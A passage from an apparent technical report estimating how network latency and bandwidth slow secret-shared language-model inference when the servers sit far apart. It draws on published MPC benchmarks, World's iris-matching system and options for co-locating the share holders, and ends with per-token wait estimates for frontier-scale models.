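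Which protocol is faster can depend on the simulated network's latency and bandwidth. With 21 parties on a simulated WAN, Zhang and colleagues' protocol computed ReLU for 4,096 numbers in 7.4 seconds, while an older protocol took 11.3. By the researchers' count, the new protocol needs 12 rounds instead of 8, but it sends only about a third as much data. At 40 ms, its 12 rounds take only half a second, so bandwidth decided the result. Based on the same measurements, the older protocol would probably be slightly faster at 250 ms and ten times the bandwidth, taking about 4.7 seconds to the new one's 5.0.

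Calculated delays may also leave out some of the waiting time. In Huang and colleagues' figures, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 need about 10 round trips per layer, while Seo and colleagues' real servers needed about 55 per layer for ResNet-18, a similar network. The third party and less optimised software probably account for part of the difference.

### Where simulations exaggerate the delay

Simulations can also overstate how much distance slows computation. A limit of 100 megabits per second is close to the speed Seo and colleagues measured between Seoul and Stockholm, but their servers were very small. Governments that split a frontier model would presumably pay for larger servers and better connections, so sending data would take much less time.

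Running both parties on one machine can reduce the available bandwidth even further. In the *BlindStep* tests, about 85 seconds of the sort's running time did not depend on the RTT or local computing. At 100 megabits per second, that is almost exactly the time needed to send both parties' data one after the other. The two directions apparently shared a single limit, whereas most long-distance connections carry data at full speed in both directions at once. With separate limits, the transfers could have taken about half as long.

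Most simulations also slow every link equally, but in a real group of share holders, two might be in neighbouring countries and only the third overseas. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (2022) presents protocols for three and four parties that can evaluate billions of logic or arithmetic gates per second even when most links have long delays and low bandwidth. A test with the same delay on every link would not show this advantage. But gates per second is a measure of total output. A user waiting for one answer would benefit only if the protocol also avoided the slow links in most rounds, as the three-continent system from 2019 did.

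## Measured time per token for language models

Zhou and colleagues found in their review that most tests of MPC on transformers stop at models the size of BERT, which reads text but does not write it. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights under MPC. Zhao and Fang have since run Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights, on a system called SOAL (*Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, 2026).

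The table gives the main results for models with at least 6 billion weights. In every case the researchers assume semi-honest parties. The PermLLM and FuseFSS times leave out preparation.

| System | Model | Parties | Who can read the weights | Network | Tokens processed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | LLaMA-7B | 3 | None of the three | Cloud servers, 0.1 ms RTT | 8 | 200 |
| PermLLM | ChatGLM-6B | 2 and a helper | One party | Simulated, 10 ms RTT | 1 | 3 |
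| FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B | 2 and a dealer | Both, by default | Two graphics cards, RTT not stated | 64 | 8.9 |
| SOAL | Llama2-7B | 2 and a dealer | One party | Two graphics cards, RTT not stated | 512 | 194 |
| SOAL | Mixtral 8x7B | 2 and a dealer | One party | Two graphics cards, RTT not stated | 512 | 668 |

Only PUMA uses the setup that a model split between governments would need, in which the owner hands out shares and no computing party can read the weights.

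### LLaMA-7B on three servers

Later papers, including Zhou and colleagues' and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), usually quote PUMA's speed as about five minutes per token, the figure in PUMA's full title. The measured times were shorter and depended on the length of the prompt. Generating one new token took 122 seconds after a four-token prompt. After an eight-token prompt, it took 200 seconds and the servers sent 1.79 GB.

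Generating two tokens after the eight-token prompt took 365 seconds. The second token added 164 seconds and 2.06 GB of data. The servers would send about that much if they processed all nine tokens again (nine-eighths of 1.79 GB is 2.02 GB). Ordinary chatbots avoid this reprocessing by storing the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. Without one, each new token takes longer than the last.

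PUMA also hides which token enters the model. The servers compare the secret token number with every entry in the vocabulary, then use the results to select the matching row of the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. These comparisons can all happen in the same rounds, so they increase the amount of data sent more than the time spent waiting for messages.

Distance added almost nothing to the 200 seconds. The round-trip time between the three servers, rented from Alibaba, was 0.1 ms, so even 9,000 round trips would have taken less than a second. Nearly all the time went to computing on ordinary processors, and a long link would add its delay to that time.

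### One layer at two distances

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence of how large that delay would be. They timed a single transformer layer with a width of 4,096, the same as in LLaMA-7B, under PermLLM, PUMA and MPCFormer. MPCFormer is an earlier system built on Knott and colleagues' framework. They ran the tests on one machine and simulated two links, one with an RTT of 10 ms and a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second, the other with 20 ms and 100 megabits per second. They compare these RTTs to those between Tokyo and Osaka and between Berlin and London.

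| System | Data (MB) | Rounds, as reported | No added delay (s) | 10 ms link (s) | 20 ms link (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCFormer | 3,074 | 53 | 1.37 | 26.15 | 259.65 |
| PUMA | 33 | 1,500 | 8.82 | 11.45 | 14.40 |
| PermLLM | 0.49 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The paper labels the data column "Mb", which normally means megabits, but the numbers only make sense as megabytes. A standard layer of this width has 12 × 4,096² weights, or about 201 million. If both parties send every masked weight as a 64-bit number, they send 3,072 megabytes in total (of 1,048,576 bytes each), almost exactly the MPCFormer figure. Sending that much at 100 megabits per second takes 258 seconds, which matches the measured time.

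MPCFormer is slow on these links because it sends the masked weights again for every run. PermLLM sends them once and keeps them. PUMA doesn't need to send them, because in replicated sharing each server multiplies the shares it already has and sends only a masked result.

For PUMA, the 20 ms link added 5.58 seconds. Sending 33 MB at 100 megabits per second should take 2.8 seconds, which leaves 2.8 seconds of waiting, or 140 effective round trips. The same calculation for the 10 ms link gives 235 round trips. The two results should agree, and the most likely reason they don't is that the simulated bandwidth limit let small messages through at full speed. In another test, PermLLM sent 1.2 million bytes over the slower link in 0.05 seconds, when it should have taken almost 0.1 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If PUMA's messages also weren't slowed by the limit, nearly all the added time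 was waiting, and the layer needed 260 to 280 round trips. A range of 140 to 280 covers both possibilities.

PermLLM needs only 8 to 10 round trips per layer. Multiplying the single-layer times by ChatGLM-6B's 28 layers gives 3.4 and 6.7 seconds per token, close to the roughly 3 and 7 seconds that Zheng and colleagues measured for the whole model. Speed stayed constant as the text grew because PermLLM uses a KV cache.

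PermLLM is this fast because it uses the shuffling described earlier, which is less secure than ordinary MPC. Its masking is also weaker. PermLLM shares ordinary fractions instead of whole numbers that wrap around, because graphics cards process fractions faster. The random mask is then only about 100 times as large as the number it hides, so a masked weight still reveals a little about the real one. Switching to whole numbers would fix this without adding round trips, but would slow the computation.

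### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen from those scores. Choosing it in secret can take the holders longer than computing a whole layer. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PUMA needed about 310 effective round trips to find the largest of 1,000 numbers, which would take 49 seconds on the Toronto–Tokyo link. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, which require more stages of comparison.

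PermLLM avoids this by showing the user shuffled scores instead of the real ones. The user picks a position in the shuffled list, encrypts it and sends it to the model's provider. The provider then uses homomorphic encryption to look up the matching token without learning the position. With 100,000 candidates, this took 0.2 seconds on the 20 ms link, compared with 12.9 seconds for PUMA.

The same tests show that a published round count is a poor guide to network delay. For the search among 1,000 numbers, Zheng and colleagues report 101 rounds for MPCFormer and about 1,700 for PUMA, but the measured times imply about 200 round trips for MPCFormer and 310 for PUMA. Each reported round therefore takes about two RTTs in MPCFormer and less than a fifth of an RTT in PUMA, presumably because many of PUMA's messages travel at the same time.

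### Function secret sharing on graphics cards

Better hardware could greatly reduce PUMA's 200 seconds of computing time. Ma and colleagues ran FuseFSS on two recent graphics cards, one for each party, and compared it with its 2024 predecessor, Sigma.

| Model and text length | Sigma, online (s) | FuseFSS, online (s) | Sigma, data sent per party (GB) | FuseFSS, data sent per party (GB) | Sigma, keys (GB) | FuseFSS, keys (GB) |
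|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 128 tokens | 1.42 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-Neo, 128 tokens | 6.33 | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.92 | 82 | 66 |
| LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 10.9 | 8.9 | Not reported | Not reported | 146 | 134 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 12.5 | 10.6 | Not reported | Not reported | 175 | 160 |

FuseFSS processed eight times as much text as PUMA in less than a twentieth of the time. Its advantage over Sigma was smaller on the LLaMA models than on GPT-2, and smaller still for short texts. With 16 tokens, LLaMA-7B took 5.6 seconds on FuseFSS and 6.1 on Sigma. Generating the keys for 64 tokens took another 5.1 seconds, not counting delivery.

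None of these runs included a long-distance link. Ma and colleagues calculate how long BERT, but not LLaMA, would take over a "WAN" with an RTT of 4 ms, which is less than the shortest RTT between London, Paris and Stockholm in Seo and colleagues' tests. The BERT projections imply 93 rounds per layer for both the 12-layer and 24-layer versions, even though the 24-layer version is also wider, so it is reasonable to apply this count to LLaMA-7B.

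The next table uses these counts to estimate the waiting time per new token for a 32-layer model such as LLaMA-7B on the Toronto–Tokyo link, which has an RTT of 159 ms. It includes only the waiting inside the layers.

| System | Round trips per layer | Basis | Waiting per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PermLLM | 8–10 | Measured on simulated links | 41–51 seconds |
| FuseFSS | 93 | Implied by projections for BERT | 8 minutes |
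| PUMA | 140–280 | Measured on simulated links | 12–24 minutes |

The FuseFSS figure may be too high, because the 38 round trips per layer that Huang and colleagues give for FSS would take only about three minutes. But the FuseFSS figure also leaves out the extra rounds for secret weights.

### Longer prompts and larger models

The prompts in PUMA's LLaMA-7B tests were shorter than most questions people ask a chatbot. Zhao and Fang used prompts of 512 tokens. On their hardware, Knott and colleagues' framework took 429 seconds to produce one token with Llama2-7B and 1,104 seconds with Mixtral 8x7B. SOAL cut these times to 194 and 668 seconds.

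Most of the gain comes from softmax. Finding the largest of 512 attention scores normally takes nine stages of comparisons. Zhao and Fang noticed that the largest score is nearly always in one of a few predictable positions, such as the first token or the last two. They put a few special tokens in front of every prompt to strengthen this pattern, then compare only four candidates. These include the true maximum in more than 90% of cases. When they don't, the largest candidate is usually close to it, and softmax gives the same proportions whichever number the parties subtract from the scores, as long as nothing overflows.

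This shortcut should help even more on a long link, though Zhao and Fang did not test SOAL with any network delay. Four candidates need two stages instead of nine, so at nine rounds per stage, as in the earlier count for one layer, they take 18 rounds instead of 81. The number of rounds also no longer grows with the prompt. The model's accuracy hardly changes, and the owner doesn't have to retrain it.

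SOAL sends too much data for most long links. The parties exchanged 261 GB for Llama2-7B and 985 GB for Mixtral. At one gigabit per second, the Mixtral data would take more than two hours to send, or half that if both directions ran at full speed. Most of the Mixtral traffic looks avoidable. About 759 GB of it comes from operations other than softmax, normalisation and activation functions, which is close to the 750 GB needed to send 47 billion masked weights in both directions. SOAL apparently exchanges these weights repeatedly, which also slowed MPCFormer. If the parties exchanged them once and kept them, the total would then fall to roughly 235 GB.

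The traffic also suggests that SOAL handles the weights as secret shares, even though the model's provider knows them. Its computing times are therefore a reasonable estimate for a model whose weights no party can read.

Two-party systems can also work without a dealer, but more slowly. BumbleBee, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, takes about eight minutes per LLaMA-7B token on ordinary processors, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

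A long conversation also slows down every later token, because the model has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. *MPCACHE* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-2 with 512 tokens of text and found that attention took most of the time under both two-party and three-party MPC. Its system discards tokens that seem irrelevant to all later ones, then selects the small groups of remaining tokens that matter most for each new token. This made generating text 1.8 to 2 times as fast and cut the data sent by a factor of 3.4 to 8.4. Ranking the groups requires comparisons in sequence, though, so the gain could be smaller on a link where delay matters more than the amount of data.

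### How one test reached 157 days

The most alarming figure in this literature comes from a model far smaller than most language models. In *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series*, Fenaux, Xie and colleagues (2026) wanted to let several banks detect fraud together without showing each other their customers' transactions. They chose transformers because they handle long sequences well, and tested models with 1 million to 86 million weights on Knott and colleagues' framework.

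Running the smallest model entirely under MPC took 13,880 seconds, nearly four hours, for one customer's history of up to 1,534 transactions. Processing the dataset's 1,000 customers one at a time would take about 157 days. Fenaux and colleagues timed three sequences and calculated the times for the others.

The main problem was the length of the sequences. Attention compares every transaction with every other, which gives about 2.4 million scores for a full-length history. The model does this four times in each of its four layers, so softmax has to process about 38 million scores. The model also used so much of the memory on an 80 GB graphics card that the researchers could process only one sequence at a time. Distance was not the cause, because the simulated RTT was 1 ms and even 100,000 round trips would have taken less than two minutes. On a simulated link with an RTT of 40 ms, the run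 did not finish.

The researchers then took attention out of MPC. Each bank runs its own part of the transformer on readable data and contributes only a summary, and a smaller network combines the summaries under MPC. With the largest model, a batch of 64 customers took 139 seconds on the 40 ms link. When the researchers also moved most of the combining network out of MPC, the time fell to 3.1 seconds.

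| | Combining network fully under MPC | Most of it public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, as reported | 32 | 33 |
| Data per batch (MB) | 1,732 | 19 |
| Time at 1 ms RTT and 1 gigabit per second (s) | 15 | 0.64 |
| Time at 40 ms RTT and 100 megabits per second (s) | 139 | 3.1 |

The number of rounds barely changed, so the whole gain on the slower link came from sending less data. Sending 1,732 MB takes 139 seconds at 100 megabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second it would take 1.4 seconds, so making most of the network public would save very little time. Governments with fast connections would therefore see a speedup much smaller than 44-fold.

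The method also lowers accuracy. The model that ran fully under MPC classified 86.9% of the fraud cases correctly, and the fastest version 76.7%. The evidence that the public summaries are protected is an experiment in which a trained attacker could not tell which bank a summary came from, but a better attacker might still succeed. A more basic problem for a secret model is that each bank can read the weights of the part it runs.

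Each reported round lasted about two RTTs, as in the MPCFormer test. When there was little data to send, the 32 rounds took roughly 2.6 seconds, or about 65 RTTs of 40 ms each. Both systems run on Knott and colleagues' framework. Seo and colleagues used it too, so the same doubling might explain part of the unexpectedly long waits between their servers in Seoul and Stockholm.

### Large models on real links

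As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of a secret-shared language model of any size between continents. The large models that researchers have run over real distances expose either the weights or the user's text.

Besides Mistral 7B, Cunningham split the 12-billion-weight Mistral NeMo between two machines in the same way. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama 4, a public model with 400 billion weights. A laptop and a desktop computer used the model on a remote server with an RTT of about 10 ms and received 7 to 33 tokens per second. The server sees the prompt and runs the whole model, and the user's computer checks that the server ran it correctly. A full answer takes a single round trip, so distance has little effect on speed.

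Maverick can also hide the prompt, but then the user's computer has to mask the input to every matrix product and wait for the result. Merbaum and colleagues consider this mode practical only on short links, and tested it on Qwen2.5-72B with graphics cards wired directly together. The matrix products alone make the system sensitive to distance, even though the user's side computes softmax and the activation functions on readable numbers. MOSAIC, a competing system, also hides the weights from the outside graphics cards. It still relies on one trusted card that handles readable values, so someone must choose which country to put that card in.

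*Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hardware enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, already allow confidential use of language models on a large scale. Cryptographic methods need less trust in hardware but more computing. An enclave holds the readable model in one place, so the model's secrecy depends on the chip's maker and on whoever has physical access to the machine.

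FHE avoids the waiting between rounds and can now generate text without the user's help during generation. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which the server chooses each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model. With GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, one token took 544 seconds on a single high-end graphics card, after 4,630 seconds for the prompt. PUMA produced a token with the same model in 15.5 seconds at an RTT of 1 ms. Zheng and colleagues' timings for a layer of this width imply about 2,000 round trips for the 12 layers, so PUMA would also take 544 seconds per token at an RTT of roughly 260 ms, about the RTT between Seoul and Sweden. Counting the rounds needed to choose the token would lower this break-even RTT. But Kanpak and Unat's system is designed to protect the prompt,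 and encrypting the weights as well would raise it.

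## Deployed systems and the case for neighbouring servers

Several organisations already run secret-shared computation for the public, though not on language models. They appear to keep the servers close together when the computation needs a lot of communication. The computations they run across continents need very few exchanges.

### Matching irises with three servers

World, Sam Altman's digital-identity project, gives each person a single ID. A camera called an orb turns each of the person's irises into a 12,800-bit code, and three servers compare the new codes with every code on file to stop anyone from registering twice. The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* (2026) cites a company figure of nearly 18 million users.

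The servers hold only shares of the codes. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The orb writes each bit as 1 or −1, or as 0 where something such as an eyelash hides the iris. Multiplying two codes place by place gives 1 where they agree, −1 where they differ and 0 where either is hidden, so the sum of the products measures how alike the irises are. This sum is a dot product, the operation repeated in matrix multiplication. Each server multiplies and adds its own shares and sends only the total, so checking one code against a million others takes about 2 MB of messages, compared with about 3 GB if the servers worked on single bits.

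The servers then test whether the total passes a threshold, without seeing either number. The threshold depends on how many places are visible in both codes, which a second dot product counts. The test works like the sign check in a ReLU.

The system checks each eye at 31 slightly different rotations, so one person needs 62 codes. In the main test, the servers checked a batch of 32 people against 4.2 million stored codes, or 8.3 billion pairs, in 1,940 ms. The dot products took 371 ms of that, with about 25,600 multiplications per pair. The comparisons took the other 1,569 ms, even though each one handles only a single 32-bit number.

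Communication probably explains most of this imbalance. Each server sends about 21 bytes per comparison, or 175 GB for the batch, at nearly 900 gigabits per second. Bloemen and colleagues rented eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards per party from Amazon, with network connections of up to 3.2 terabits per second, and let the cards send messages without going through the CPUs.

Bloemen and colleagues expected the servers to share a data centre, so they kept the amount of data low and accepted more rounds of communication. Their design compares numbers by passing carries up one place at a time, which takes 31 rounds for a 32-bit number. Merging carries in blocks would take about five rounds.

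If World moved its servers apart, limited bandwidth would slow the computation more than latency would. At the 250 ms round-trip time between Seoul and Stockholm, 31 round trips take about 8 seconds, and all 8.3 billion comparisons could share them. Sending 175 GB at the 120 megabits per second that Seo and colleagues measured on that route would take more than three hours.

Neural networks use the same two operations, but World's servers in effect run a single, very wide layer, while a language model runs dozens of layers in sequence. World's timings therefore show how much secret-shared arithmetic graphics cards can do in parallel, but not how long one user would wait for a language model.

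A language model would also need more arithmetic. Graphics cards multiply 8-bit whole numbers quickly, so Bloemen and colleagues cut each 16-bit share in half and do three 8-bit multiplications. A 32-bit share takes ten. By the same pattern, the 64-bit shares common in language-model tests would take 36.

### Who runs World's servers, and where

Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) describes an early version of World's system with three servers, two of which belonged to Worldcoin, as the project was then called, and its partner company Tools for Humanity. Any two servers could rebuild the iris codes, so the security firm's auditors recommended more independent operators. They also objected that all three servers ran on Amazon's cloud and warned that placing them together "can hinder the independence of nodes". The audit did not cover the infrastructure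 itself.

They were also concerned that the protocol assumes semi-honest servers, so a single malicious one could undermine it. *BioBind* (2026), a design for linking biometric checks to digital credentials, still describes World's published protocol as semi-honest and dependent on an honest majority.

In May 2025, World handed the system to outside operators, and its own organisations no longer run any of the servers. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in South Korea, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), the previous system showed the servers how similar two irises were,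 while the new one reveals only whether they match.

Neither outlet gives the servers' location, but the announced speed suggests they are close together. Crowdfund Insider reports about 50 million comparisons per second. If each one compares two people and takes 62 code comparisons, the servers make 3.1 billion code comparisons per second, in line with the 2024 test. At 21 bytes per code comparison, each server would have to send about 520 gigabits per second, over 4,000 times the connection speed between Seoul and Stockholm.

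Amazon's network rules also suggest that World's servers are close together. Crowdfund Insider says each operator uses an Amazon machine with 3,200 gigabits per second of RDMA, a method that lets one computer write directly into another's memory. Amazon provides this through a device called the Elastic Fabric Adapter. According to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*, the adapter's fast traffic can't leave an availability zone, which is one data centre or a small group of them. If World's operators use the adapter's fast traffic to reach each other, all their servers are in one zone.

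However, the fast traffic can't cross between separate virtual networks either, so the operators would have to put their servers in a shared one to use it. Otherwise, they would have to use Amazon's ordinary connections, which do work between zones. The servers are probably at a single site, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

World's next design could be more sensitive to delay. Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale* describes a search method that links each stored code to a few similar ones. The servers compare a new code with one small group, move to the closest match, and repeat. Not having to check the whole database saves a great deal of data and removes the need for specialised hardware. But each step depends on the previous one, so the servers would wait for many more messages in sequence, as they do with a language model.

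### Services that can run across continents

The Next Web reports that TACEO, an Austrian company that helped build World's system, has a network with nodes in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that World uses this network. But those nodes may not match irises. TACEO lists a different service, an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), as the one in production for World's "uniqueness verification". A copy of TACEO's documentation lists identity matching as still "in active integration".

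An OPRF uses a secret key to turn an input, such as an identifier, into a fixed random-looking code without showing the input to the key holder. In a textbook version with three servers, each holds one share of the key, *k*₁, *k*₂ or *k*₃. The user converts the input to a number *h*, picks a random number *r*, and sends *hʳ* to every server. Each server raises *hʳ* to the power of its share and sends back the result. The user multiplies the three replies, which adds the exponents, and then cancels *r* to get *h* to the power *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃.

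The servers never have to contact each other, and the user waits for only one round trip. A user in Toronto would get a reply from Tokyo in about 159 ms, so distance hardly matters. The same structure could not run a language model, because a model needs many successive multiplications in which both factors are secret.

Collecting statistics also works well with distant servers. Exposure Notifications Private Analytics collected figures from Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Each phone split its data between two servers with separate operators. Servers can add shares without exchanging messages, so each one could total its own shares from many phones before the operators combined the results. The servers also had to check that the phones had sent valid data, but they could do this for many phones at once, and nobody was waiting for an immediate answer.

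More demanding uses remain rare. Liu and colleagues cite early examples at Meta and Google, but say adoption is limited and isolated because performance is poor.

### How much a short link can save

Liu and colleagues tested how much existing software benefits from a very fast connection. They connected two servers directly by cable and used MP-SPDZ to multiply a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix by a list of 1,024 numbers. When they replaced the 10-gigabit connection with a 200-gigabit one that supports RDMA, the program ran more slowly.

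The researchers' first RDMA version collected data in large buffers before sending it. This suits garbled circuits, which send one long stream, but it delays the small messages of secret sharing. MP-SPDZ also used several threads, and on such a fast link, switching between them took longer than sending a message. When the researchers sent each message immediately and used a single thread, the program ran about ten times as fast as the original. A similar redesign of EMP-Toolkit, a framework for garbled circuits, made it about 4.5 times as fast.

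Part of the tenfold gain may come from how slow the original connection was. Its round-trip time was about 0.8 ms, four times what Seo and colleagues measured inside one Amazon zone. On the new connection, a message took about 0.001 ms each way.

Liu and colleagues also estimate a much larger gain, up to a thousandfold, for moving from a long-distance network to a fast local one. They call this estimate optimistic. It multiplies three factors of ten: one from earlier comparisons of local and long-distance networks, one from their redesign, and one from spreading the work over more processor cores, which they have not yet tried.

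The first of these factors is too low for a single request between continents. LeNet, for example, slowed 234-fold between Seoul and Stockholm. BERT-Base's 2,500 round trips would take more than six minutes between Toronto and Tokyo, but about five milliseconds on the new link. Shortening the link further would save almost nothing, because BERT-Base would still need five seconds of computing.

### Three ways to be neighbours

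Liu and colleagues want separate organisations to place their servers next to each other while each keeps control of its own. Wealthy organisations could build small data centres in the same city block, each with its own staff and guards. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, so the owners could connect every server to a partner server next door for a fraction of the servers' price.

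Cloud companies that built such sites could rent them out. A hospital, or a model's owner, would split its data into shares and give one to each company. The shares would still travel a long way, but only once. Liu and colleagues knew of no such service. They rely on the companies' concern for their reputations to prevent collusion, but a government could order a company to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

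Everyone else could use colocation centres, commercial buildings where customers install their own machines and the landlord supplies power and network connections. This is possible today, but the landlord has physical access to all the servers and could attach a device that reads their memory. Liu and colleagues suggest putting the servers in tamper-proof cages that cut the power or erase the data if somebody opens them. They leave the design to future research and mention human guards as an alternative.

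All three arrangements may place the servers under the same government, a weakness that Liu and colleagues concede. Their one exception is two data centres on opposite sides of a national border.

This exception also covers servers tens of kilometres apart. Light takes 1 ms to travel through 100 km of fibre and back, so BERT-Base's round trips would take 2.5 seconds in total at that distance. Vienna and Bratislava are about 55 km apart. Near Basel, three holders could have servers in Switzerland, France and Germany within a few kilometres of each other.

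However, geography limits the choice of countries. Neighbours with good fibre links are often close allies whose courts and intelligence services cooperate. The United States and China, which might have the strongest reasons to refuse each other's requests, do not share a border. Adding one distant holder to a group of neighbours would bring back most of the delay, at least in an additive scheme.

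### Hardware embassies

One party could send the other a small sealed computer instead of moving a whole data centre. *Establishing Cooperative Computation with Hardware Embassies* (Glova, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for a client who wants to use a company's server without revealing any data. The client stores an encryption key in the device, ships the device to the company's data centre, and then sends it encrypted inputs over the internet. The device carries out the many exchanges with the server over a local connection.

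The device can be slow because the server does more of the work. In the garbled-circuit steps, the server prepares the circuits and the device only evaluates them, which takes half as much computing. The server also does the homomorphic encryption arithmetic for the matrix products.

Glova and colleagues used two ordinary servers and reduced the clock speed of one to imitate a sealed device a fifth as fast. They compared a simulated long-distance link (40 ms and 200 megabits per second) with a local one (0.6 ms and 10 gigabits per second). All three neural networks they tested were small image classifiers.

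| Network | Speedup, device as fast as the server | Speedup, device five times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | 10.2 | 2.95 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers | 6.9 | 2.33 |
| Small colour photographs, 8 layers | 5.0 | 1.85 |

Running times rose linearly with the delay, so the device would compare more favourably over an intercontinental link. Glova and colleagues also estimate that a special chip for evaluating garbled circuits would speed up the networks by a further factor of 1.19 to 1.52.

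The proposal is poorly suited to a split frontier model. In Glova and colleagues' design, the server has the model in readable form, and the device protects only the client's input. If the weights were secret-shared, the device would need a share of every one of them. For a model with a trillion weights, 64-bit shares would take up 8 TB, about the memory of 100 H100 cards. The work would also no longer be unequal, because each holder would have to multiply by its own shares.

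Larger devices are harder to make tamper-resistant. The American standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, has two levels that require a strong enclosure and a reaction to tampering, such as erasing the data. Glova and colleagues note that most devices at these levels are things like USB drives and security cards, which are too small even for their own proposal, but they expect the techniques to work on somewhat larger devices. Their hypothetical device uses 6 watts, while a hundred H100 cards use around 70 kilowatts, and all that heat would have to leave the enclosure without creating an opening for tampering.

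A government is also a more capable attacker than those the standard's usual customers face. It could keep the device for months, practise on identical hardware, and measure the device's power use through the power supply, which the host controls. Glova and colleagues concede that no single technique detects every kind of tampering. Light sensors, for example, detect only attacks that use light.

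A sealed device might still do a smaller job, such as storing the key that decrypts a holder's share. If somebody tampered with the servers, the device would erase the key, making the encrypted share useless. But while the model was running, the share would have to be readable in the ordinary servers' memory, outside the seal.

### Operators, custody and legal authority

"Separate servers" can mean that different organisations administer the software and hold the passwords, that different people have physical access to the machines, or that different governments can order them seized. Servers that are far apart are usually separate in all three ways, but neighbouring servers may be separate in only some.

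| Arrangement | Separate operators | Separate physical custody | Separate legal authority over the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holder's own data centre, in its own country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbouring buildings across a border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbouring buildings in one country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cages in a shared colocation centre | Yes | Only if the cages or guards hold | No |
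| A sealed device in another holder's data centre | Yes | Only if the seal holds | No |
| Separate accounts in one cloud data centre | Yes | No | No |

World's current system probably belongs in the last row. Its operators answer to different courts, which gives some protection. But Amazon owns all the machines, and American law can require a company to hand over data it controls even when the data is abroad. An order to Amazon could therefore bypass the operators. World is developing secure hardware enclaves to limit what the operators can do, and these might also make it harder for Amazon to read the servers' memory.

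This risk may be acceptable for iris codes, but when several governments want to stop each other from obtaining a model, the main problem is the host country's power over the machines. Its police could enter two neighbouring buildings on the same morning, even if the owners had carefully separated their staff.

A treaty could restore some of the legal separation. In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement for a "data embassy", a set of Estonian government servers in a Luxembourg data centre with protection similar to that of diplomatic premises. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. A similar agreement could cover a whole room of graphics cards, more than any existing sealed device can hold. The foreign share holder would still depend on the host government to honour the agreement, and would need servers that erase their keys if someone forced their way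 in.

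## An estimate for frontier-scale models

Any figure for the speed of a frontier model split between continents is an extrapolation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose how many layers their leading models have. The nearest substitutes are open-weight models, whose developers publish the architecture. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. That model is old by the standards of the field, so the estimate also needs a recent design, such as Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Almost every layer of Kimi K3 contains hundreds of alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, of which each token uses 104 billion.

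The waiting time for one token is then:

*waiting time = effective round trips per layer × layers × RTT*

Tests on simulated networks supply the round trips per layer: about 8 for Zheng and colleagues' shuffled values, 38 for FSS, and 210 for ordinary secret sharing, which converts shares into bits for every comparison. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives:

| Method | Round trips per layer | Round trips per token | Wait at 70 ms | Wait at 250 ms |
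|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | 8 | 1,008 | 71 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| FSS | 38 | 4,788 | 5.6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share conversion | 210 | 26,460 | 31 minutes | 1.8 hours |

Generating a 500-token answer with a model's weights split between Seoul and Stockholm would take 35 hours with shuffled values, a week with FSS and 38 days with share conversion.

The last two counts come from BERT-Base, a 12-layer model with less than a three-thousandth of Llama's weights. Applying them to Llama is reasonable because widening a layer makes its messages bigger without adding more of them. Llama's activation function needs one extra multiplication, which makes little difference. The bigger uncertainty is that other measurements give different counts. The 93 rounds per layer implied by Ma and colleagues' projections would raise the FSS figure at 250 ms from 20 to 49 minutes, and PUMA's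 140 to 280 round trips would put ordinary secret sharing between 1.2 and 2.5 hours. The shuffled-value figure has a security problem instead, because it comes from a system in which one party can read the weights, and researchers have broken the shuffling.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to choose the next token. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, finding the largest of 100,000 scores took about 240 effective round trips with MPCFormer and 440 with PUMA, after subtracting computing and transfer time. That would add one to two minutes per token at 250 ms per round trip.

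### Depth matters more than size

The largest models don't necessarily have the longest waits, because they are not the deepest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another Chinese mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights in only 61 layers. The waits below are per token at 250 ms.

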